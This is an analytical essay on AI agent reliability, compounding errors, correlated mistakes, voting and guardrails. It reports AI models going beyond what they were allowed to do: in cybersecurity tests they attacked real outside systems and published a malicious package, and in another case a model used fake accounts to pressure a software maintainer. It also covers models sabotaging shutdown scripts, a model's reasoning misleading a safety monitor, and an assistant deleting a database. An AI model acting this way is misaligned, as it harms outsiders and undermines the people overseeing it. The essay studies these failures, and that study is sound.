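The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, which is still on the conference's website, calls the measure simply "incoherence". RobertM objected that this could lead readers to confuse it with the ordinary meaning of the word. By the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same output for every input is perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million is extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever fails. RobertM saw no reason to conclude that such a model could not pursue a goal of its own.

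In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher distinguished this from two other meanings of coherence that the paper had not studied, which were how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run resemble one another. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligence.

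The team then revised the paper and the blog post. Both now use "error-incoherence" or "error incoherence" for the measure, and the post describes the measure's relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". The team also changed a claim that the results "are evidence" about future failures to say that they are "a piece of evidence". The revision is incomplete, since the summary at the top of the post still contrasts "incoherence" with "systematic misalignment".

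That contrast is the weakest part of the argument. A consistent error on a science question usually means that the model lacks some knowledge or has learned something false, not that it has a wrong goal. A model concealing a wrong goal could answer every test question correctly and show no bias until it acted on that goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs clear targets, such as a right answer or a software test, which limits what it can measure about hidden or open-ended goals. Their results come from models available in mid-2025, and extending them to far more capable systems is speculative. The results are therefore weak grounds for expecting future failures to be accidents rather than the pursuit of wrong goals.

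### Variation without contradiction

Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent model may vary its answer because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. In one experiment, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. Later researchers found that the sabotage largely stopped once the instructions said clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority. In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues made models choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so some of the preferences measured with forced choices may be little more than noise.

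To rule out these explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either involve high stakes or have an obvious right answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model group the answers so that no one could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. They used the group sizes to calculate an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two incompatible views.

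The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. Graham and colleagues stress that a good score does not prove a model coherent, because they deliberately chose questions that are easy to answer consistently and on which contradictions are hard to excuse.

Models with additional training on narrow data were much less consistent. GPT-4.1 described itself the same way all 20 times, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. That version averaged about 2.4 positions per question. It also got worse at school math, so a general loss of ability may explain part of the inconsistency, but other narrowly trained versions contradicted themselves without any such loss. For two versions trained on politically slanted economics answers,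 mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data made them as consistent as the original model. A company that trains a model only on its own offers might run into the same problem, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Where repeated runs part ways

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. One would expect slower divergence if errors accumulated gradually. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run counted, and considerable variation remained even when the system always chose the most probable token.

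A small early difference can therefore grow, as the critics say errors do, but it is not necessarily an error. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models and found that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to those tools. Variation in the choice and order of tools predicted failure, but variation in the details did not.

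In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer each of 200 questions ten times. The questions required combining facts from several texts, and the agents could search for a text, open it or give a final answer. The table shows how many different action sequences each model used per question. It also shows, among the questions each model usually got wrong, how many it answered using at most two different sequences.

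| Model | Accuracy | Sequences in ten runs | Wrong by a consistent route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 32% |

The two most accurate models varied least across runs, and their mistakes were the most consistent. This conflicts with the idea that capable models fail mainly at random, but the comparison covers only four models. The figures for consistent mistakes are also somewhat too high, because about 30 percent of the answers counted as consistent mistakes on the hardest questions were correct but written slightly differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

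Questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences. Part of this is automatic because a longer run has more places to differ from another, so it doesn't show that one mistake led to the next. The rise in error-incoherence with length doesn't show this either. Accumulating random mistakes would produce it, but so would a single early choice between two strategies, or a hard question that a model answers differently from run to run. This rise is therefore better support for premise 5, that models contradict themselves, than for premise 1, that errors multiply over steps. Even for premise 5, it shows only what share of the errors varies between runs, not how many errors there are.

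An agent's success on one run is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next. Mehta cites a benchmark of simulated customer service on which GPT-4o completed 60 percent of tasks in a single attempt. When given eight attempts at each task, it succeeded every time on only 25 percent. Like GPT-5 on METR's tasks, GPT-4o was much more dependable on some tasks than on others, and a single attempt at each task could not have shown which were which.

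## Whether checks and guardrails stop the errors

A check on a neural network can either correct mistakes so that the task succeeds or block harm whatever the model does. For example, several copies of the pricing agent can correct mistakes by reading the contract separately and comparing their answers. An ordinary program can block harm by stopping any offer with a discount above 5 percent. Because this program doesn't check the contract, it lets a wrong discount of 4 percent through, but it always blocks one of 15 percent.

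A check that catches half of all mistakes is useful for the first job. Whether it is good enough for the second depends on how bad the missed mistakes are.

### What voting can correct

Suppose five copies of a model answer a question independently, and each is right 90 percent of the time. The majority is right if at least three copies are, which has the probability

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1 percent

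With nine copies it is 99.9 percent.

If every copy shares half of these errors, all the copies give the same wrong answer on 5 percent of the questions, and more votes can't correct it. Five votes reach 94.9 percent accuracy, and no number of votes can exceed 95 percent. Averaging had the same limit in *The Hot Mess of AI*, where it removed variance but not bias.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model picks the right one of two answers 40 percent of the time, the majority vote of five independent answers is right only 32 percent of the time.

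### A million steps without an error

Voting works best on very small steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A system built on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, made all of them correctly.

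The system used a separate set of calls to the model for each move, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative (the worst case), then

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This holds because every sequence of votes that gives the right answer a lead of k has a mirror image that gives the wrong answer the same lead. The mirror image is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original sequence. The table shows the resulting chance of making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

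| Lead required | 0.1% of votes wrong | 1% of votes wrong | 10% of votes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 35% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% | practically 0 |
| 4 votes | practically 100% | 99% | practically 0 |
| 8 votes | practically 100% | practically 100% | 98% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so at an error rate of 0.1 percent, a lead of four would be enough for a task a thousand times as long. LeCun's formula still applies, with e as the error rate after voting, which is about one in a billion for a lead of three.

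Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The prompt contained the full strategy, so each move had one right answer, and the system could compare votes by exact match. The model needed only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so each call started without a long history, which also prevented self-conditioning. No move took effect until the vote was over. Because the experimenters knew the right answers, they could also measure the error rate in advance on a sample of moves, and the rate stayed about the same as they added disks.

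The errors also had to be mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. At an error rate of about 0.1 percent, each run would contain about ten errors, so the trials would have revealed widespread shared errors but not a few error-prone moves in a million. In the full run, the model was wrong much more often than usual on certain moves, for no apparent reason, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. The system reduced this problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because such answers tended to come from confused reasoning. If the model had preferred a wrong answer on even one move, voting would probably have selected that answer.

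Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle and that they tested only the execution of a known plan. The result refutes the claim that a fixed error rate per step makes very long tasks impossible. It applies much less to work like negotiating a contract, where people don't know the steps in advance and two good answers rarely match word for word.

### Mistakes that models share

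Using different models instead of copies of one model might make errors more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies and had different designs.

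These figures show how often two models give the same answer when both get a question wrong, but not how often both get it wrong. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. And if the answer key is mistaken, models that give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error, which would affect the most accurate models most.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. In its simplest form, for questions with two possible answers, it is

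(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two independent models are each 90 percent accurate on questions with two possible answers, both are right on 81 percent and both are wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent. If they instead agree on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, which is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

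Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, whereas the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote doesn't identify which one. When models got a question wrong, on average 87 percent of them chose the same wrong option. Weaker models alone don't explain the vote's lower score, since 15 independent models that were each right only 75 percent of the time would reach about 98 percent by majority.

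A model that checks another's work also catches fewer errors when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the checker answers each question itself and objects when the answers differ, and both models are wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the checker catches at least 90 percent of the first model's mistakes. If they share half of their errors, it catches at most 50 percent. A central checker in a team of agents has the same weakness if it runs on the same model as the others.

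Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was justified because the more similar models were often better, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

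The models in these two studies date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures may no longer hold. But a second model is less useful as a check when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and a different brand name is no evidence that it avoids them.

### Proof checkers

Mathematicians can check proofs in the programming language Lean, which works quite differently from a neural network. A person or a model writes the proof in enough detail for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step against the rules of logic. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that anyone can export a proof and check it independently. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

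In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for a person to check, and Lean's developers confirmed it the next day. If a model wrote that many lines without any check, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal mistake, the proof would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being correct. A checker that rejects invalid steps keeps the model's mistakes out of the finished proof, however many it makes along the way.

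In an earlier release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems, without checking them completely. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it, so it had spread between documents much as premise 3 describes. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

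About 42 percent of the main results came with machine-checkable proofs, according to OpenAI's repository, which Infobae cites. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts that have no Lean proof. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors found within a day.

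A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so this mismatch probably does little harm.

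*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* makes a more serious complaint about OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It argues that the company's Lean-checked result proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If so, every step is valid but the proof answers an easier question. A program that checks only the pricing agent's arithmetic has a similar weakness.

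### Warnings that nobody uses

Finding a mistake helps only if something then corrects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31 percent of the runs, a tool or an agent flagged a problem, but no response removed the error.

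The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully. Another limitation is that a language model labeled the runs. Still, the results suggest that a component dedicated to reading the existing evidence and acting on it could have prevented many of these failures without better outside detection.

Going back to an earlier saved state would often not have helped either. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

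A safeguard can cause a failure. In one set of 58 failed runs, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that was directing the others. The filter may have been right to stop the agent, but the surrounding software treated the stopped run as finished and issued a final answer that no agent had written. This finding came from a text search and does not depend on the language model's labels.

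### Worden's case for an enclosure

For the second job, blocking harm, Worden's position is the strictest. His argument has four steps:

1. Engineers can trust a device in cases they did not test only if they have a theory of it that is simple enough to reason with, and tests confirm the theory.
2. Nobody can have such a theory of a large neural network. The only complete description is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to predict an output from it is to run the network.
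3. Passing a test therefore shows only that the network passes that test.
4. Safety must rest on an outer component that can veto the network's output, and that engineers understand well enough to prove the whole system safe.

Worden claims that the second step is true in principle, not just because of what we don't yet know. He thinks further training can't help because it makes the complete description longer. But safety engineers don't need a complete theory. Worden's own example is the steam locomotive, which is complicated but has the simple property that it very rarely leaves the rails. That property alone lets engineers ignore everything that could happen in fields and on beaches.

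Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that formal methods, which prove statements about a system mathematically, can verify small neural networks, but not networks of the size that concerns them. Whether a property can be proved therefore depends on the network's size and on having a precise statement to prove, not on the use of neural networks as such.

Researchers have only partial theories of large language models. Yoon and colleagues explain negation as a shift in the network's internal state. Their explanation is much shorter than a list of weights, but removing the shift restored the original answer less than half the time, which is far too unreliable for a safety guarantee. Worden is therefore right that no adequate theory of a large network exists today, but he hasn't shown that none is possible.

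The third step is wrong as he states it, because random sampling supports conclusions about untested cases even without a theory of how the device works. His multiplication program passes 120 tests. If the testers drew those 120 at random from the multiplications that users request, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of requests give a wrong result, though they still can't be sure of the next result. Meyerson and colleagues relied on this kind of inference when they used a sample of moves to choose the voting rule for a million moves.

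Sampling becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. Testers need about 3 million random tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million uses. They must repeat the tests if the model or the kind of request changes, and the result does not hold against someone who deliberately looks for failures. These limits support Bloomfield and Rushby's more moderate view that testing alone is not enough when the stakes are high.

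Worden also allows exceptions that fit poorly with his third step. He accepts that a self-driving taxi is safe if it is expected to be safer than human drivers and nobody can sabotage it, and that a medical network may be worth using if it diagnoses better than doctors. People can make these comparisons only by extrapolating from a sample of journeys or patients.

His conclusion is still reasonable for harms that are too rare or too serious to measure by sampling. An outer component with a veto can work even if engineers understand nothing about the network, as long as they can define what the component must stop.

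### Layers of simpler guards

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend guards around the network, in several layers rather than one. Each layer is simpler than the one it protects, and the last is made of conventional components that engineers can fully analyze.

In one example, a self-driving car approaches an object on the road. The main system classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second system, also based on machine learning but with a simpler model of the road, detects only a possible danger and changes lanes. If both fail, an automatic emergency brake stops the car. The brake uses ordinary control equations and a simple sensor such as radar, so engineers can show that it works within a narrow range of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at speeds below 80 miles per hour.

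The second system only has to make the emergency brake act less often, not guarantee safety. Reducing hard braking matters because it can cause a rear-end crash.

The layers help less if they tend to fail in the same situations. If the main system fails once in 1,000 situations and the guard independently misses one dangerous situation in 1,000, both fail together once in a million situations. But if the main system fails mostly in heavy rain, which also affects the guard's sensor, the guard might miss one in ten of the main system's failures. Both would then fail together once in 10,000 situations, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse parts are generally more reliable, but say the benefit is hard to demonstrate or estimate in any particular case.

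A safety check can inherit a mistake from the system it protects. If it tests a car's planned action against the main system's picture of the road, and that picture omits a pedestrian who is in the road, the check will approve driving straight ahead. The last safety check therefore needs a simple sensor of its own.

Worden's enclosure uses no machine learning in the guard, but this makes it much harder to build for a language model. In his design, conventional software has to turn everything the user and the model write into precise facts, compare them with a model of the world, and block anything outside a certified range. He calls this a challenging research problem. He also suggests an easier route, in which neural networks write programs along with proofs that the programs are safe, and a conventional checker rejects invalid proofs. Lean shows that such proof checking works. How much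 the proofs would mean depends on how well someone can define "safe".

### Harm that no rule describes

Both approaches need a definition of what the guard must prevent. Part of that definition is easy for a car, which must not hit anything and can usually stop. Bloomfield and Rushby's fault tolerance also depends on well-defined safety requirements, because a guard can't detect an error without them. People may use a general-purpose language model in a school, a bank or a hospital, and its developers can't list the dangers of uses they don't know about. They can only guard it weakly, using broad standards such as law, ethics and reputation.

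Worden's guard has to predict how an output will affect people, but theories of social behavior are much less precise than physics. He wants the guard's probabilities to reflect this uncertainty, so that it blocks more outputs when their effects are unclear. This may make the guard safe, but it could also block a large share of useful work. For instance, it might have to block a truthful medical answer because it can't predict how a frightened reader will respond.

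Knowing where a system will operate makes the problem easier. Bloomfield and Rushby's full report cites an analysis of two systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognizes faces for criminal courts and police. The analysis examined the surrounding people and institutions as well as the software, and found previously unrecognized dangers in both systems. Such an analysis can turn some social harms into requirements that a guard can enforce, but it can't show that every harm has been found.

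In the pricing example, the company can easily enforce a maximum discount or require a signature for any offer above $100,000. The maximum works even if every model misreads the contract in the same way, and so does the signature requirement, as long as the person who signs reads the contract. It is much harder to write a rule against a letter that is accurate in every figure but leads the customer to expect a discount next year as well.

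## Whether unreliability makes a system unsafe

Premise 7 goes from unreliable to brittle and then from brittle to unsafe, but neither step follows automatically. An unreliable system may do equally badly in every setting, and a brittle one may fail harmlessly. For example, when the car-park camera can't read the new lettering, an attendant can see that it has stopped working and open the barrier. A camera that kept reporting plates but got them wrong would be more dangerous. Brittleness matters for safety mainly because it makes past tests a poor guide to a new setting, so nobody knows the error rate there.

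### Error rates and total harm

Even a known error rate doesn't settle how much harm a system does. Roughly,

expected harm = uses × errors per use × share of errors that nobody reverses in time × damage per unreversed error

Suppose the pricing agent writes 1,000 offers in its first year and gets 1 percent of them wrong, and each wrong offer costs $64,800, as the misread discount did. The ten mistakes cost $648,000. By the third year, the agent's error rate has fallen to 0.1 percent, but the company uses it to write 100,000 offers. The 100 mistakes cost $6.48 million, so the total loss is ten times as large even though each offer carries a tenth of the risk.

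Growth can also make mistakes harder to reverse. At four offers per working day, an employee can reread them all and might catch nine of the first year's ten mistakes. At 400 a day, nobody has time to reread them, and all 100 of the year's mistakes go out. The loss grows a hundredfold, from $64,800 to $6.48 million, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes per offer.

The company may still have been right to use the agent. If employees would have got 0.5 percent of the same offers wrong, they would have made 500 mistakes. The company should compare the agent with the alternative when deciding whether to use it, and consider the total loss when deciding how much to spend on safeguards.

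### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and on simulated airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

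| Dimension | What the twelve measures cover | Trend in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions | Near the maximum for the first two, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both | Better match, mixed results on telling successes from failures |
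| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Markedly fewer violations |

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate in customer service and very small on the assistant tasks. The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the finding may not hold for models from late 2026.

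"Reliability" here includes consistency across repeated runs, even if every run fails. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures in five runs give a score of 1, while three successes give 0.04. The overall consistency score also falls when an agent reaches the right result by different routes, which may matter to an auditor but rarely harms a customer.

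More importantly for premise 7, Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. The headline result is therefore not evidence that agents have stayed equally dangerous, and they improved on the separate safety measures. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, much like the pricing agent's mistake.

The safety score has a similar problem. It is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1 percent. The score therefore treats a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one, whereas deleting a company's database can cost thousands of times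 as much as misfiling a document. The measurements also depend on a language model to judge violations, and those for customer service cover only 26 tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but without a reviewer, each of those failures takes effect.

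### A score that depends on the setup

GPT-6.2 Astra appears to be a current example of brittleness. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, it scored 100 percent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3 percent in the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the benchmark's organizer, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in the adapted one. The gap was wider at its low reasoning setting, where it scored 17.5 and 98.0 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the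 ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The performance gap reflects more than brittleness, because losing one's train of thought before every move is a large and relevant change. A person who had to play from only a few notes would also do worse. Part of the gap therefore measures how well the model takes notes. A purer test of brittleness would leave the model's memory intact and change the colors of the puzzle pieces.

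ARC Prize still has a reason to keep the standard setup, since it compares all companies' models under the same conditions and thinks a truly general AI should cope with them. In practice, a company that connects a strong model to its own software and unknowingly discards the model's reasoning between steps may get a much weaker agent than the published score suggests.

### Tests that reached real systems

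Several incidents in 2026 allow a more direct test of whether danger comes from accumulated mistakes. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. They said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

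| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found credentials that opened the real internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found no solution, then came across a real company with nearly the same name | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into a neighboring system, and stopped on recognizing a real company |
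| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It disabled its own target by mistake, and the command for giving up did not work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read personal information |

These incidents also show why a low average rate offers little reassurance about safety. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these seven runs, a rate of about one in 69 million. But only about 2 percent of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and far fewer can have combined it with a hacking task that had no proper solution. When Anthropic simulated that combination, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke bad behavior, so the true rate for this combination is probably lower, but it could still be millions of times the average.

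The damage also depended on who installed the package. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies, which try out new packages in isolation. One still leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database.

### Compounding error or competent pursuit

In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the open connection was the fault and the attack on outsiders was the failure. The error between them differed by model. Mythos 5 kept reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. Opus 4.7 recognized a real company but assumed the exercise included it.

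In parts of the Mythos 5 run, one mistake seems to have made the next more likely. Anthropic showed the output of each tool call, without the run's history, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of the outputs as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning identified such signs for about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, its answer was yes up to 88 percent of the time, but by the time it published the package, the answer was almost never yes.

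Another experiment inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40 percent when three more of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", and it resembles self-conditioning. However, the reminder may have had less effect because it was no longer the latest message. Testing the reminder with three harmless turns after it would have helped to separate these explanations.

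The early Opus 4.6 run best fits the idea of compounding error. The model's own mistake made the task impossible, and it tried to give up eight times before and during the break-in. A working way to give up might have prevented the harm. When Anthropic offered the internal research model one in replays, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

But accumulated error can't explain how Mythos 5 managed to publish the package. It did so after about 1,400 actions, having tried many email providers and searched for a phone number to register with. If each action had a 1 percent chance of going irreparably wrong, LeCun's formula would give the model less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting that far. The model recovered from many dead ends. The persistence that makes an agent useful on long tasks made the harm possible here, although the model never found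 what the exercise had asked for.

The model's false belief that its surroundings were simulated was only part of the cause. In replays, Anthropic added evidence that the surroundings were real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

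Opus 4.7 responded better to correction. It took some action against the real company in 69 percent of unedited replays, in 23 percent after a notice on the company's system forbidding access, and in none after a firm instruction from the operator. But it mistook the same company for the target in four separate runs, so comparing those runs would not have revealed the error.

Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures. The later assessment attributes them to two forms of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning that favors whatever lets the task continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their task, coordinated with others or hid what they did.

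A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute supports the view that mistaken belief was only part of the problem. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the test and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the rates vary a lot. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's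 replays from one point in the run, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

The model thus contradicted itself, as described in premise 5, while its actions continued toward the same goal. Its faulty reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a model. The monitor would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the stated reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. It flagged about 50 percent without that reasoning.

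### Accidents and wrong goals

People who expect AI to fail through incoherence, as Sohl-Dickstein does, mainly fear accidents. Others fear a capable system that consistently pursues a wrong goal, a worry that Mazeika and colleagues raise about coherent preferences. Greater reliability reduces the first danger but can increase the second. For example, an agent that cannot repair its slips is more likely to complete a 500-step task if it makes fewer of them, even when the task serves a wrong goal.

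| | 1% of steps wrong | 0.1% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of slips | 5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of finishing without a slip | 0.7% | 61% |

Both changes are good if the agent is doing what people want, but a harmful plan that needs all 500 steps is now about 90 times as likely to succeed.

Suppose that one run in 10,000 follows such a plan. The improvement prevents 4.5 slips per run on average and adds about 60 completed plans per million runs. It does more harm than good only if a completed plan is more than about 75,000 times as damaging as a slip. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about two quantities in this invented example, how often systems pursue wrong goals and how much damage a successful plan could do. Preventing slips is almost certainly worth more than avoiding the extra completed plans for an agent that prices spare parts, but this is much less clear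 for an agent that can break into computer networks.

Robustness doesn't guarantee good behavior either, because a model can resist an attacker's instructions and still go too far in serving its user. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. It also reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Rabanser and colleagues likewise warn that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing goals its user did not intend.

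Incoherence offers only weak protection. A single wrong action can cause an accident. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Harmful plans can also succeed through repetition. An agent with a 0.7 percent chance of completing the 500-step plan would succeed about seven times in a thousand attempts. An agent that can recover from its slips, as Mythos 5 did, needs far fewer attempts.

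A change of course sometimes prevents harm. The internal research model stopped when it recognized a real company, but in replays from that moment it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the model's decisions to continue or stop are closer to independent or strongly correlated. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, half of all runs would end within about 120 actions. If the decisions are strongly correlated, most runs might continue until something else stopped them.

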